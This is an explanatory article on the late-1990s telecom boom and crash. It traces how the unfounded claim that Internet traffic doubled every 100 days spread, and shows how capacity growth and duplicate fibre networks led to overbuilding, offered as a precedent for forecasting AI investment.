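# What the telecom boom's failed forecasts teach about predicting AI capabilities and investment

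## The telecom boom and the crash of 2000 to 2002

The telecom boom was a surge of investment in communications networks in the late 1990s, and the crash was the collapse of share prices, jobs and companies that followed. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article by Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and calls the market forecasts of the time "highly inaccurate". Carriers, the companies that own and run networks, borrowed heavily to build for the explosive growth in demand that executives, analysts and officials expected. Internet traffic roughly doubled each year, but the carriers had assumed much faster growth. People who argue today about artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts and data centre investment often cite the episode as a precedent.

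### The network and its parts

Most households in the 1990s reached the Internet through an Internet service provider, a company such as America Online that took calls from a customer's modem over an ordinary telephone line. The provider passed the customer's data to a backbone, one of the long-distance networks that join regional and local networks into the Internet. Large businesses often leased a line straight to a backbone instead, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Backbone companies competed for customers but also had to exchange data with one another so that their customers could reach those of other backbones. *The Digital Handshake* (Kende, 2000), a working paper for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, cites a trade magazine's count of 42 national backbones.

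Backbones run on optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. A fibre carries no data until someone attaches transmission equipment to its ends, and engineers call it "dark" before that and "lit" afterwards. Wavelength-division multiplexing, which spread through the industry during the 1990s, sends many signals through one fibre at once, each on its own colour of light. If a fibre carries 10 gigabits per second on one colour, its owner can raise that to 80 gigabits per second by using eight, without laying new cable. The technique multiplied the capacity of old cables as well as new ones, so the length of fibre in the ground became a poor guide to how much data a network could carry.

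### Traffic, capacity and revenue

Traffic is the volume of data a network carries. Capacity is the volume it could carry if its installed links were full. Utilisation is traffic divided by capacity, averaged over a stated period. People often confused these measures during the boom, and a small case from Britain shows the errors that can result.

On 28 May 1998 JANET, the network of British universities and research institutions, doubled its link to North America from one line of 45 megabits per second to two. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) gives the link's daily traffic before and after the upgrade. Both researchers worked at AT&T Labs, and Andrew Odlyzko became the best-known critic of the period's traffic claims. On Thursday 21 May the link carried 275.5 gigabytes from the United States to Britain, 59.4% of its capacity in that direction. On Thursday 4 June it carried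 343.2 gigabytes, or 37.0%. Capacity had doubled, but traffic had grown by only 25%. JANET's press release described peaks, reporting afternoon usage above 80 megabits per second out of a possible 90. It did not say how often those peaks occurred, so it could be accurate and still give the impression that the new capacity had filled up at once.

If JANET had been a business charging by the gigabyte, and competition had cut its price by 30% over the same fortnight, the 25% rise in traffic would not have made up for the lower price. Revenue would have fallen by 12.5% (1.25 × 0.7 = 0.875), even though capacity had doubled.

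The price cut is hypothetical, but real networks also earned very different amounts for the traffic they carried. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that American mobile phone users generated about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes), while the country's Internet backbones carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes. Mobile companies took in at least $49 billion that year, and sellers of Internet connections took in under $25 billion. The Internet therefore carried roughly 13 to 23 times as much traffic for about half the revenue.

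Capacity is the hardest of the three to measure. It jumps when a carrier upgrades a link, carriers keep some of it idle as backup, and much of the fibre is dark or uses only a few colours of light. Few carriers published details. Coffman and Odlyzko concentrated on traffic partly because only traffic grew with any regularity.

### From a government backbone to the bankruptcies

The US government owned the main backbone of the early Internet. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, set up NSFNET in 1985 to link supercomputer centres. From 1987, Merit Network, a non-profit in Michigan, ran it with IBM and the long-distance carrier MCI. NSF's rules barred general commercial activity on the network. As commercial backbones appeared in the early 1990s, NSF decided to leave the business to them and designed four exchange points, in San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington,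 where these networks could pass data to one another.

*Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) describes the handover from Merit's side. NSF wanted the regional networks off its backbone by 31 October 1994. None met that deadline, and some were three or four months late. Most moved to MCI or its rival Sprint. NSF (1995) announced in May that the backbone had closed at midnight on 30 April 1995.

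The closure of NSFNET ended the best public measurements of Internet traffic, so nobody outside the carriers could measure the total directly during the years when forecasters most needed it. Coffman and Odlyzko's table of American backbone traffic gives precise figures from NSFNET up to December 1994 and a question mark for 1995. From 1996 on they had to estimate, and the top of their range for 2000 is 75% above the bottom. As late as October 2001, GAO found no public data good enough to judge how competitive the backbone market was, and it recommended that the FCC reconsider what data it collected.

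Internet use took off at just this point. Web browsers made the Internet easy to navigate, and in 1995 web pages became the largest source of traffic. *Happy Birthday, Backbone* (Kende, 2015) puts the number of Internet users that year at 16 million. By the end of 2000 the United States had about 150 million.

Congress passed the Telecommunications Act in 1996, chiefly to open local telephone service to competition. The Act encouraged many competitive local carriers, new firms offering phone or data service against the established local company, but contained nothing about long-distance backbones. Four newcomers to the long-distance market (Qwest, Level 3, Williams and IXC, later renamed Broadwing) began building nationwide fibre networks alongside those of AT&T, Sprint and MCI. WorldCom entered mostly through acquisitions. In 1998 it took over MCI, which had more than two and a half times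 WorldCom's revenue. WorldCom's bids depended on its share price continuing to rise.

Telecom shares peaked in March 2000. By September 2001, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, an index of communications equipment makers had fallen 86%, a loss of $793 billion to shareholders. The index for long-distance companies had fallen 65%. Equipment makers fell further because their sales depended on carriers continuing to build, and a carrier short of cash can stop building long before it stops serving customers.

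The most famous failures came in 2002. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy protection in January. On 25 June WorldCom announced that it had misreported $3.85 billion of costs, and it filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), commissioned by WorldCom's board, found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries. WorldCom also wrote off about $80 billion of the stated value of its assets.

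Fraud does not explain the crash. Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, told the Senate Commerce Committee on 30 July 2002 that WorldCom's shares had already fallen from over $60 to around $1 the day before its scandal broke. In the same hearing, printed as *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2006), he gave the totals that people still quote: nearly 500,000 telecom jobs lost in the United States, about $2 trillion of market value lost in two years, and, by some estimates, nearly $1 trillion owed by telecom companies worldwide. Powell expected that lenders would never recover much of that debt.

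These figures measure different things, so they can't be added together. Market value is the share price times the number of shares, so most of the $2 trillion was never money spent on cables. The debt is a closer measure of spending on the networks, though it also paid for takeovers and radio licences. The job figure has some support in the same hearing. The committee's chairman, Ernest Hollings, gave losses of 317,777 jobs for 2001 and 165,840 for the first half of 2002, about 484,000 in total.

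The networks kept running. Powell counted 23 bankruptcies among fixed-line and fixed-wireless companies since November 2001, with only minor interruptions for customers, and said traffic was still growing at "historically formidable rates".

### Doubling time

Forecasters in the boom usually stated growth as a doubling time, the time in which a quantity growing at a constant rate doubles. If traffic doubles every *d* days, then 365/*d* doublings fit into a year, and each one multiplies traffic by two. The annual growth factor is therefore

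G = 2^(365/d)

and the percentage growth is 100 × (G − 1). To go the other way, divide 365 by the base-2 logarithm of G. Small differences in doubling time turn into enormous differences within a few years:

| Doubling time | Growth factor in one year | Growth factor in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12.6 | about 312,000 |
| 4 months | 8 | about 33,000 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | about 380 |
| 1 year | 2 | 32 |
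| 2 years | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 12.7 years | 1.056 | 1.3 |

The bottom row shows the growth rate of American telephone calls over the twentieth century, 5.6% a year. If a carrier had built for the growth rate in the top row and demand had grown at the rate in the fourth, after five years it would have had nearly 10,000 times the capacity it needed. No carrier built on that scale, but the calculation shows why the assumed doubling time mattered more than almost any other number in a business plan.

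The formula can also be used to check whether a source's figures are consistent. Harris and Gerich write that NSFNET traffic grew 500% in the year to 1989, and in the next sentence that it doubled every seven months. Growth of 500% means a factor of 6, or a doubling about every four and a half months, while doubling every seven months gives a factor of only 3.3 a year. Perhaps the seven months is an average over a longer period. Percentages cause much of this confusion, since growth of 100% is a factor of 2 and growth of 1,500% is a factor of 16. Loose wording adds to it. Coffman and Odlyzko use "about doubling each year" for growth of anywhere from 70% to 150%, which corresponds to doubling times from about 477 days down to 276.

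Even if a doubling time accurately describes past growth, using it to forecast assumes that the growth rate will stay constant. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, to just over 150,000. At that rate, the country would have had about 200 billion modems by the end of 2000. Forecasters around 1970 instead projected slower growth of 25 to 30% a year, and growth in the 1970s seems to have matched their projections.

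### What people were forecasting

"The forecasts were wrong" is too coarse a verdict to learn much from, because people in the 1990s were predicting several different things.

Some traffic forecasts were too high, most notoriously the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Others were too low. Around 1990, most carriers and equipment makers expected demand to keep growing at about the pace of voice calls, roughly 10% a year. Traffic forecasts are the easiest kind to test, provided that someone has measured the traffic.

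The capacity needed to carry a given amount of traffic depends on how full links run and how quickly transmission equipment improves. Around 1995, the conventional wisdom was that eight colours of light per fibre would be enough for the foreseeable future, but the industry soon went far past that. A contributor to a National Academies Press volume instead expected a shortage soon, with demand growing eightfold a year while communications capacity improved by a factor of about 1.5.

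Forecasters also tried to predict which network services people would use, and how soon. Their record was already poor before the boom. Telephone companies tried several times over four decades to sell video calls, but customers did not want them. The designers of ARPANET, the military-funded forerunner of the Internet, had not planned for email, yet by 1973 it made up about three-quarters of the network's traffic.

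Forecasts of industry structure were about how many companies a market could support and which would survive. Lawmakers made one when they expected the 1996 Act to bring lasting competition in local service. Lenders in effect made one whenever they financed another national network on much the same route as the last.

Investors cared about profit, the forecast that could go wrong in the most ways. An investor who correctly predicted enormous traffic growth could still lose everything if prices fell faster than traffic grew, if too many rivals built networks at once, or if the debt came due before the customers arrived. Powell told the Senate Commerce Committee that carriers had learned this during the meltdown, when traffic kept growing but revenue did not keep up.

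## The claim that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days

The best-known traffic figure of the boom came from Mike O'Dell, chief scientist at UUNET, a backbone company that had belonged to WorldCom since 1996. He estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. The estimate appeared in a 1997 white paper from Inktomi, which sold software for keeping copies of popular web pages close to their readers. In the same paper, O'Dell warned that "the capacity crunch is real" and that demand would outrun supply for the foreseeable future. Dreazen (2002), in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, identified the white paper as the first formal mention of the figure.

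### How the figure spread

The US Department of Commerce repeated the estimate in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a report on Internet business published on 15 April 1998. On page 8, the department credited the estimate to UUNET and cited the Inktomi paper in an endnote. But in a list of examples of the Internet's growth on page 2, it wrote only that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". The Associated Press opened its story that day with the same statement and attributed it to "the government". Readers of the opening alone could not tell that the figure came from a company with an interest in high expectations.

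*The Failure of Good Intentions* (Sidak, *Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2003) chronologically lists more than 60 appearances of the claim. Vice President Al Gore used it in May 1998, and officials in Hong Kong and Australia did so that July. Lucent, which made network equipment, put it in an annual report, and the South Australian police put it on a web page about computer crime. William Kennard, then chairman of the FCC, was still using it in 2000. Several of these sources cited the Commerce Department report or a newspaper story about it, so the repetitions are not all independent evidence. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the versions in Commerce Department and FCC reports.

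Reed Hundt, Kennard's predecessor at the FCC, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. Galbi's *Growth in the "New Economy"* converts this to growth of 1,663% a year, but the correct figure is 1,563%, because traffic growing at that rate reaches 16.63 times its starting level in a year. Two years after the book came out, Hundt told Dreazen that there had never been enough traffic to justify all the networks.

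The figure also reached investors directly. Odlyzko's *Internet Growth* reports that James Crowe, head of the new carrier Level 3, used it in a meeting with financial analysts about the third quarter of 2000. Crowe argued that if traffic doubled every three or four months, the US fibre supply could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. According to ClickZ, a trade publication, companies copied the number unchecked into their share prospectuses, and industry analysts copied it into their reports.

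Some people repeated the claim even though their own organisations had better data. In March 2000 the executive chairman of LINX, the London exchange point where networks pass data to one another, said that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so". Odlyzko's slides *Internet Growth Myths* (2001) compared this with statistics on a LINX website, which implied a doubling time of between 180 and 230 days, depending on how one calculated it.

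### Capacity mistaken for traffic

When O'Dell and John Sidgmore, the executive in charge of WorldCom's Internet business, talked about growth from 1997 to 2001, they usually meant capacity rather than traffic, and only UUNET's capacity. Odlyzko wrote this in August 2010 on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), a forum for the engineers who run large networks. Sidgmore's paper for a May 1998 conference was fairly explicit that UUNET was gaining market share and that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly. In the discussion that followed, Bob Lucky, another industry insider, asked about traffic growth, and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently thinking that was what Lucky had asked about.

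O'Dell explained the difference himself in an email of 28 November 2000, which Soo (2000) forwarded to the NANOG list. He wrote that UUNET's traffic, which he called "offered load", was doubling every year, and that UUNET had to double its capacity about every four months to handle it.

He measured capacity in gigabit-route-miles, the speed of each link multiplied by its length. A 1-gigabit link counts as 100 if it connects cities 100 miles apart, and as 2,000 if they are 2,000 miles apart. In a network of two cities and one link, twice the traffic needs twice the capacity. A real network has many cities, any computer can exchange data with any other, and the popular destinations change without warning. The carrier therefore needs links along many routes, each with room for a surge, so its capacity has to grow faster than its traffic.

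This could explain a few years of rapid building, but it probably could not hold for long. The number of possible links rises roughly with the square of the number of cities, but O'Dell named only 35 metropolitan areas that held a significant share of the population. Once a carrier has connected those, it has few large cities left to add. If traffic doubles each year and capacity grows eightfold, after three years a network has 64 times as much capacity per unit of traffic as it had at the start.

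Going by O'Dell's own numbers, UUNET seems to have come close to doubling every 100 days for a while. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) reproduces them from a talk O'Dell gave at Stanford in May 2000. In mid-1997, UUNET's American network had the equivalent of 5,281 miles of 622-megabit line, which grew to 38,485 miles a year later and 268,794 the year after that. O'Dell said in the talk that the network was growing tenfold a year, but these figures give a factor of about seven, or a doubling every 130 days.

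Odlyzko extrapolated the capacity claim backwards to see how long it could have been true. In March 2001 UUNET claimed on its website to have enough 622-megabit line to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. He took this as the figure for the end of 2000, assumed eightfold growth each year, and calculated that UUNET would have had an eighth of a mile in December 1994. He divided by eight once too often, because the two dates are only six years apart. The correct answer is about one mile, equivalent to roughly 400 miles of 1.5-megabit line, which is still far too little for a national network. The website figure may have been out of date, since O'Dell had already counted more miles in mid-1999, and that would weaken this calculation.

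Sidgmore's statements were also hard to reconcile with one another. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1999) notes that he said in a single interview that WorldCom's Internet revenue was doubling each year and that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold each year. Both could be true if UUNET had cut its prices by a factor of five, but its prices had not fallen recently.

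After the crash, WorldCom officials told Dreazen that the 100-day figure had always referred to capacity. But people familiar with UUNET told him that the company had routinely counted capacity as traffic, and some of its executives' statements can't have referred to capacity. In a 1997 press release, WorldCom described Internet traffic as "almost doubling every quarter". In September 2000 Kevin Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, told the *Washington Post* that Internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. Two months later O'Dell wrote that traffic doubled once a year.

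Jessica Yu, who took part in the 2010 discussion, remembered the claim differently, as a statement about UUNET's own traffic over a limited period. This may well have been true for a few months, but it can't have been true for years. If all Internet traffic doubles in a year and one company's grows 12.6-fold, the company's share rises more than sixfold. The US Department of Justice put WorldCom's share of Internet traffic at about 37% in June 2000. At that pace, its share would have been 6% a year earlier and under 1% the year before that, when the Commerce Department was already calling UUNET one of the largest backbone providers.

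### What traffic actually did

Coffman and Odlyzko estimated the traffic on American backbones in December of each year. The growth factors in the right-hand column are calculated from their figures. Where they gave a range, the calculation compares the low end of one range with the low end of the next, and likewise for the high ends.

| December | Terabytes a month | Growth factor since the previous December |
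|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| 1995 | ? | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92 over two years |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 2.0 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 |

From 1990 to 1994, traffic grew 16.3-fold, almost exactly doubling each year. Over the next two years it grew by a factor of 92, which the two researchers round to 100. That is a factor of about 9.6 a year, or a doubling about every 112 days. From 1996 to 2000, traffic grew by a factor of between 13 and 23, or a factor of 1.9 to 2.2 a year.

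O'Dell's 100-day doubling time therefore described 1995 and 1996 fairly well. Traffic grew far faster in those two years than before or after. Dreazen attributed this spurt to web browsers and to flat-rate pricing, which let customers stay online without paying by the hour. Coffman and Odlyzko noted that the Inktomi paper contained no data from after 1996. The Commerce Department published the 100-day figure more than a year after the spurt ended.

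The spurt also distorts any average that includes it. From December 1994 to December 2000, traffic grew by an average factor of about 3.3 to 3.6 a year, doubling roughly every 200 days. That is much slower than the growth during the spurt and much faster than in the years that followed.

Odlyzko described the estimates after 1994 as extrapolations from limited evidence, so the regular doublings from 1998 on are partly his and Coffman's assumption. Their estimate for 1997 started from home users. About 20 million American accounts were each online for 25 hours a month and downloaded an average of 5 kilobits per second, or about 1,000 terabytes a month in total. Businesses had more computers than homes did, so total traffic had to be at least 2,000 terabytes. The public exchange points, where backbones exchanged some of their traffic, carried about another 1,200 terabytes that the researchers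 could check directly. Traffic there had been growing by about 100% a year since late 1996.

Networks that published their own measurements provide better evidence of the growth rate. Traffic on the link from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss university network, grew steadily at 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001. The link had been badly congested until SWITCH tripled its capacity in December 1998. Traffic then grew faster for a short while before returning to its old rate. If demand had been doubling every 100 days and only a lack of capacity had held traffic back, traffic should have jumped.

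Other analysts estimated faster growth than Odlyzko did. RHK, a telecom consulting firm, put it at about 200% a year, or a doubling every 230 days. In 2001, Larry Roberts, one of the designers of ARPANET, also released higher estimates than Odlyzko's through his company, Caspian Networks, which was developing routers, the machines that direct Internet traffic. CAIDA, a research group that measures the Internet, agreed with Odlyzko that traffic had doubled every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the 1990s. Analysts had reason to disagree, because carriers kept their data private and different networks grew at different rates. AT&T's Internet traffic, for example, was growing about fourfold a year at the end of 2000. But even fourfold growth means a doubling every six months, so none of these figures supports the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days.

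### Checking the claim with arithmetic

Nobody needed the carriers' data to see that something was wrong. Coffman and Odlyzko began with the roughly 15 terabytes a month that NSFNET carried at the end of 1994 and assumed that traffic then doubled every three months. Six years contain 24 such periods, so by the end of 2000 monthly traffic would have reached

15 × 2^24 ≈ 250 million terabytes.

Divided among 150 million American users, this is about 1.7 terabytes each. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits and a month has about 2.6 million seconds, so each user would have been receiving

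(1.7 × 8 trillion) / 2.6 million ≈ 5 million bits per second,

day and night. Most users at the time had modems that could manage 28,000 bits per second at best, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day. The actual traffic of 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes works out at only 400 to 700 bits per second per user, averaged around the clock.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact doubling time or starting date. With a doubling time of 100 days instead of three months, the total for December 2000 is 59 million terabytes, or 1.2 million bits per second for each user. A doubling time of four months gives about 4 million terabytes. Coffman and Odlyzko called this only slightly less absurd, which somewhat understates the difference, since it is 64 times smaller than the three-month total. But every user would still have to receive data continuously at three times the speed of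 a modem. The calculation starts before the spurt, but a later start gives a similar result. Traffic of 1,500 terabytes at the end of 1996, doubling every 100 days, would reach 37 million terabytes four years later.

The claim also fails when checked against capacity. Odlyzko calculated that if the 1994 backbone had doubled every three months for six years, the country would have needed over 600,000 coast-to-coast links of 2.5 gigabits per second, more than all the fibre in the ground could have carried.

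The check was less decisive when the claim was new. In April 1998 a sceptic could have taken the same 15 terabytes and applied 1,200 days of growth, or 12 doublings, to get about 61,000 terabytes a month. That is one gigabyte for each of the 62 million Americans whom the Commerce Department counted as Internet users, while a typical home user downloaded perhaps 56 megabytes. The claim was already far off, but most officials and journalists didn't know how much data people used, which they needed to know to notice the error. Two years later the discrepancy was so large that people could have seen it with almost any rough figure.

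The practical damage came from using the rate to forecast traffic. Doubling every 100 days for three years means 10.95 doublings, which multiply traffic by about 1,980. Doubling once a year multiplies it by 8, a difference of almost 250 times. A planner who applied the 100-day rate to the 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes of December 1997 would have expected 5 to 8 million terabytes in December 2000. Carriers were building networks based on such expectations.

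### Why the claim survived

In August 2010 Odlyzko asked subscribers to the NANOG list how fast they had thought traffic was growing during the boom, and what they had thought of UUNET's figure. He asked for dated evidence but would accept recollections, and he promised confidentiality to anyone who wanted it. He reported the answers in *Summary on Internet Traffic Growth Myths* (2010).

Engineers who entered the business in the late 1990s, especially at small Internet providers, tended to take the figure seriously. Many were struggling to keep up with demand on their own networks. One had seen traffic at his business grow a thousandfold in two years and had no strong reason to think this unusual. Engineers with longer experience at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the figure was false, and later recalled "rolling our eyes" at UUNET's announcements. They could see how much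 data passed between UUNET's network and their own, salespeople told them which customers were switching providers, and suppliers told them about equipment deliveries. They concluded that neither UUNET's traffic nor its capacity could be growing at the advertised rate.

This is useful evidence, but it comes from volunteers recalling events from ten or more years earlier, after everyone knew how the boom had ended. Someone in the same discussion had already misremembered. Randy Bush, a well-known network engineer, reported that O'Dell and others remembered O'Dell's figure as nine months, but Odlyzko knew of no document in which anyone from UUNET had said so. O'Dell's own slides, which show capacity growing sevenfold a year, are also hard to reconcile with what the engineers were certain of about UUNET's capacity. The engineers' recollections of traffic, however, agree with the measurements.

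Many people knew the figure was wrong, yet it lasted. Odlyzko attributes this to what he calls information viscosity, the slow spread of relevant facts that some people already know. His correspondents gave several reasons for keeping quiet. NANOG was a small community, and some of its members did not want to criticise one of their own in front of outsiders. Senior managers at Genuity, another large backbone company, decided that publicly contradicting the figure would hurt the firm because people might conclude it was losing market share.

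Engineers discussed the claim more than Odlyzko's summary suggests. In December 2000 Sean Donelan told the NANOG mailing list that its members had discussed it at length when it first appeared, a couple of years earlier. As he recalled, they had traced it to a remark by O'Dell that others had taken out of context. But investors were unlikely to come across a discussion on an engineers' mailing list.

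The claim was also useful. During the spurt, when it was true, it pushed equipment makers and local telephone companies to work faster. Afterwards it helped managers win internal arguments over money, because expansion plans got less scrutiny when people believed the Internet was growing so fast. In an account that Odlyzko was still trying to confirm, an engineer said that before the spurt, his company's engineers used to double the marketing department's forecasts, but that at the height of the boom, marketing was demanding twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary.

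Near the end of 2000, the managers of WorldNet, AT&T's Internet service, called Odlyzko to a meeting. They had been telling customers that Internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, and some customers had asked why two researchers at AT&T's own laboratory, Odlyzko and Coffman, said it was only doubling. The managers had never heard of the research, although the two had publicised it within the company. Odlyzko convinced them, and they agreed to stop repeating the tenfold figure.

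Odlyzko expected his audience at AT&T to be pleased. AT&T's Internet traffic was growing fourfold a year, so if total Internet traffic was only doubling, the company was doubling its market share every year. If the tenfold figure were right, it would have been losing more than half its share every year. But many in the audience seemed disappointed. Odlyzko thought that some had believed in the Internet dream, and that saying AT&T was falling behind had been a good way to get more resources from the company.

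Engineers' own observations could also mislead them. Several of Odlyzko's correspondents said that growth slowed in 1997 partly because the network was full. Equipment makers did not yet have the technology to handle the traffic, and local telephone companies were slow to supply lines, so O'Dell's warning of a capacity crunch was partly true. Carriers then expanded very quickly in 1997 and 1998. Anyone watching construction in those years would have seen growth close to a doubling every 100 days, although traffic had already returned to doubling once a year.

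The NSFNET statistics had ended and the carriers kept theirs private, so outsiders who doubted the claim had little to put in its place until Coffman and Odlyzko published their first estimates in October 1998. By then the Commerce Department had endorsed the higher number, and most people found it more natural to trust a government department than two researchers working from incomplete data.

### Did WorldCom mislead its rivals?

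Sidak put most of the blame on WorldCom. He argued that other carriers could reasonably believe its traffic estimates because it ran the largest backbone, nobody else could see its data, and it was giving the same estimates to its regulators. Its rivals then spent billions of dollars on long-distance networks. Sidak cited the Eastern Management Group, a consulting firm, which judged that carriers had misallocated a significant part of $90 billion of investment because of WorldCom's projections. He also suggested that WorldCom may have intended to harm its competitors by drawing them into wasteful spending. Sidak disclosed that several telecom companies had hired him to analyse WorldCom's accounting fraud and bankruptcy.

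The argument is weakest on what rivals could reasonably believe. The experienced engineers in Odlyzko's survey worked at large networks and had enough information of their own to reject the claim. Sidak quoted one of Coffman and Odlyzko's papers as evidence that carriers had relied on WorldCom's projections, but the passage is about unrealistic expectations in general and does not mention WorldCom. The paper came from AT&T, one of WorldCom's main rivals, so it is better evidence that a rival's own researchers had the right answer.

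Still, the people at AT&T who had the right answer were not the people talking to customers. ClickZ reported that senior executives at established telecom companies had discounted their own firms' private measurements, which showed slower growth, and had tried to catch up with the mythical pace. WorldCom's figure may therefore have misled a rival's managers even though the rival's engineers knew it was false. But it is hard to call this reasonable reliance when the managers only had to ask their own staff. Sidak's argument is stronger for investors, officials and new companies, who had little or no traffic of their own to measure.

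The evidence on intent is mixed. Sidgmore told a conference that UUNET's rivals were growing more slowly, which was an odd thing to say if he wanted them to think the whole Internet was growing at UUNET's pace. O'Dell stated the true growth rate of traffic in writing while companies were still building the boom's networks. And UUNET was building at nearly the rate it advertised, which suggests that its managers largely believed in the demand. But Boyne's statement of September 2000 was plainly false, and UUNET was better placed than anyone to know it. Odlyzko accepts that O'Dell and Sidgmore were mostly talking about capacity, but he told *The Economist* in 2002 that WorldCom's executives were "more responsible for inflating the Internet bubble than anyone".

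Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, thought people were looking for a scapegoat. He told Dreazen that nobody had forced these companies to build so many redundant networks. He has a point, since a carrier that believed in fast growth could still have asked how many others were building on the same route.

### Traffic growth after 2001

Coffman and Odlyzko proposed that data traffic naturally doubles about once a year, and compared this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They cautioned that the yearly doubling was not a law of nature and depended on technology, economics and how quickly people took up new services. In 2001 they saw reasonable arguments that it would continue for the rest of the decade.

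Traffic did keep doubling each year for a short time. In December 2002 Odlyzko estimated American backbone traffic at 40,000 to 70,000 terabytes a month for the end of 2001 and 80,000 to 140,000 for the end of 2002. Annual doubling had then lasted about six years since the end of the spurt, although the figures for the last of those years rest on extrapolation. Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's original designers and by then a senior vice president at WorldCom, had already told Dreazen in September 2002 that growth might be as low as 40% in 2003, because faster home connections had not increased use as much as experts had predicted. That is well under 70%, the slowest growth that Coffman and Odlyzko counted as "doubling".

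Recent growth is slower still. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025), a study of traffic at Internet exchange points around the world, found growth of 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, reported 25% and 17.2% for the same years. These figures measure worldwide traffic from particular points in the network, so they do not continue the American backbone series, but this cannot explain such a large difference in growth rates.

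The arithmetic that ruled out traffic doubling every 100 days also rules out doubling every year over a long enough period. If American traffic had kept doubling each year from 80,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2002, it would have been 4 million times as large by the end of 2024. That would be about 130 million bits per second, around the clock, for each of the 8 billion people on Earth. At the growth rates measured in 2023 and 2024, traffic takes between three and four and a half years to double.

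## How forecasts of demand led to unused fibre

A carrier that expected traffic to grow eightfold a year had good reason to lay a lot of fibre. The surplus came partly from that mistaken growth rate, but also from equipment makers multiplying the capacity of each fibre while carriers were still laying more, and from many carriers planning to serve the same customers.

### How equipment multiplied capacity

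The capacity of a route is

C = F × W × B

where F is the number of fibres, W is the number of wavelengths (colours of light) on each fibre, and B is the bit rate of each wavelength. Carriers raised F by laying cable. Equipment makers raised W and B, and Hecht, in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*, describes how fast they did it. In the mid-1990s, fibres on the busiest routes carried 2.5 gigabits per second. In 1996 the equipment maker Ciena fitted 16 wavelengths onto one fibre. Early in 1998 Lucent promised a system with 40 wavelengths of 10 gigabits each by the end of the year. Five years later, Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) used 80 wavelengths of 10 gigabits as its example of a fully equipped fibre. The same article mentions cables of up to 432 fibres, and the table shows what one of these could carry with each generation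 of equipment.

| Equipment | Wavelengths per fibre | Gigabits per second per wavelength | Gigabits per second, one fibre | Gigabits per second, 432 fibres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1,080 |
| Ciena, 1996 | 16 | 2.5 | 40 | 17,280 |
| Lucent, promised for late 1998 | 40 | 10 | 400 | 172,800 |
| Example from 2003 | 80 | 10 | 800 | 345,600 |

Between the first row and the last, the cable's potential capacity rises 320-fold with no new cable laid. This is an upper limit, since not all old fibre worked well with the newest equipment. Demand was tiny by comparison. Odlyzko put average traffic on US Internet backbones in late 2002 at about 300 gigabits per second, and Shing Yin, an analyst at RHK, put North American traffic at about 500. One fibre with 80 wavelengths could have carried either amount if all the traffic had been going to the same place.

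Whether carriers needed all this capacity depended on how fast traffic grew. Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* cites a report by the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a trade body, that backbone fibre deployment in the United States rose fivefold between 1997 and 2000. If the stock of fibre grew that much, and the best equipment could send ten times as much data down each fibre (Lucent's 400 gigabits against Ciena's 40), potential capacity rose about 50-fold. Traffic that doubled every four months would have grown 512-fold in three years, so the fibre shortage that Level 3's James Crowe described to analysts followed from his growth rate. Traffic actually grew eight- or ninefold, which carriers could in principle have handled by putting new equipment on the fibre they already had in 1997.

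Planners could also overestimate demand by applying the Internet's growth rate to everything on their networks. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that American long-distance networks carried 53,000 terabytes of voice calls a month at the end of 2000, more than the Internet and all other data combined. Voice was growing about 10% a year and other data 30 to 40%. Even if Internet traffic doubled, total traffic would have grown only about 40% over the next year. Demand for capacity probably grew somewhat faster, because Internet links were less fully used than voice links and already took up more of the installed bandwidth.

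Some dark fibre was sensible. Most of the cost of a new route goes on rights of way and digging, so a carrier that has already opened a trench can save money later by laying far more fibre than it needs. It can then buy the equipment to light that fibre in stages, down to one wavelength at a time. According to *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001), Qwest stated in a regulatory filing that lighting fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it. A carrier therefore lost little by leaving spare strands dark, but much more if it had dug an expensive trench along a route that many rivals also served.

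### Planning for the same customers

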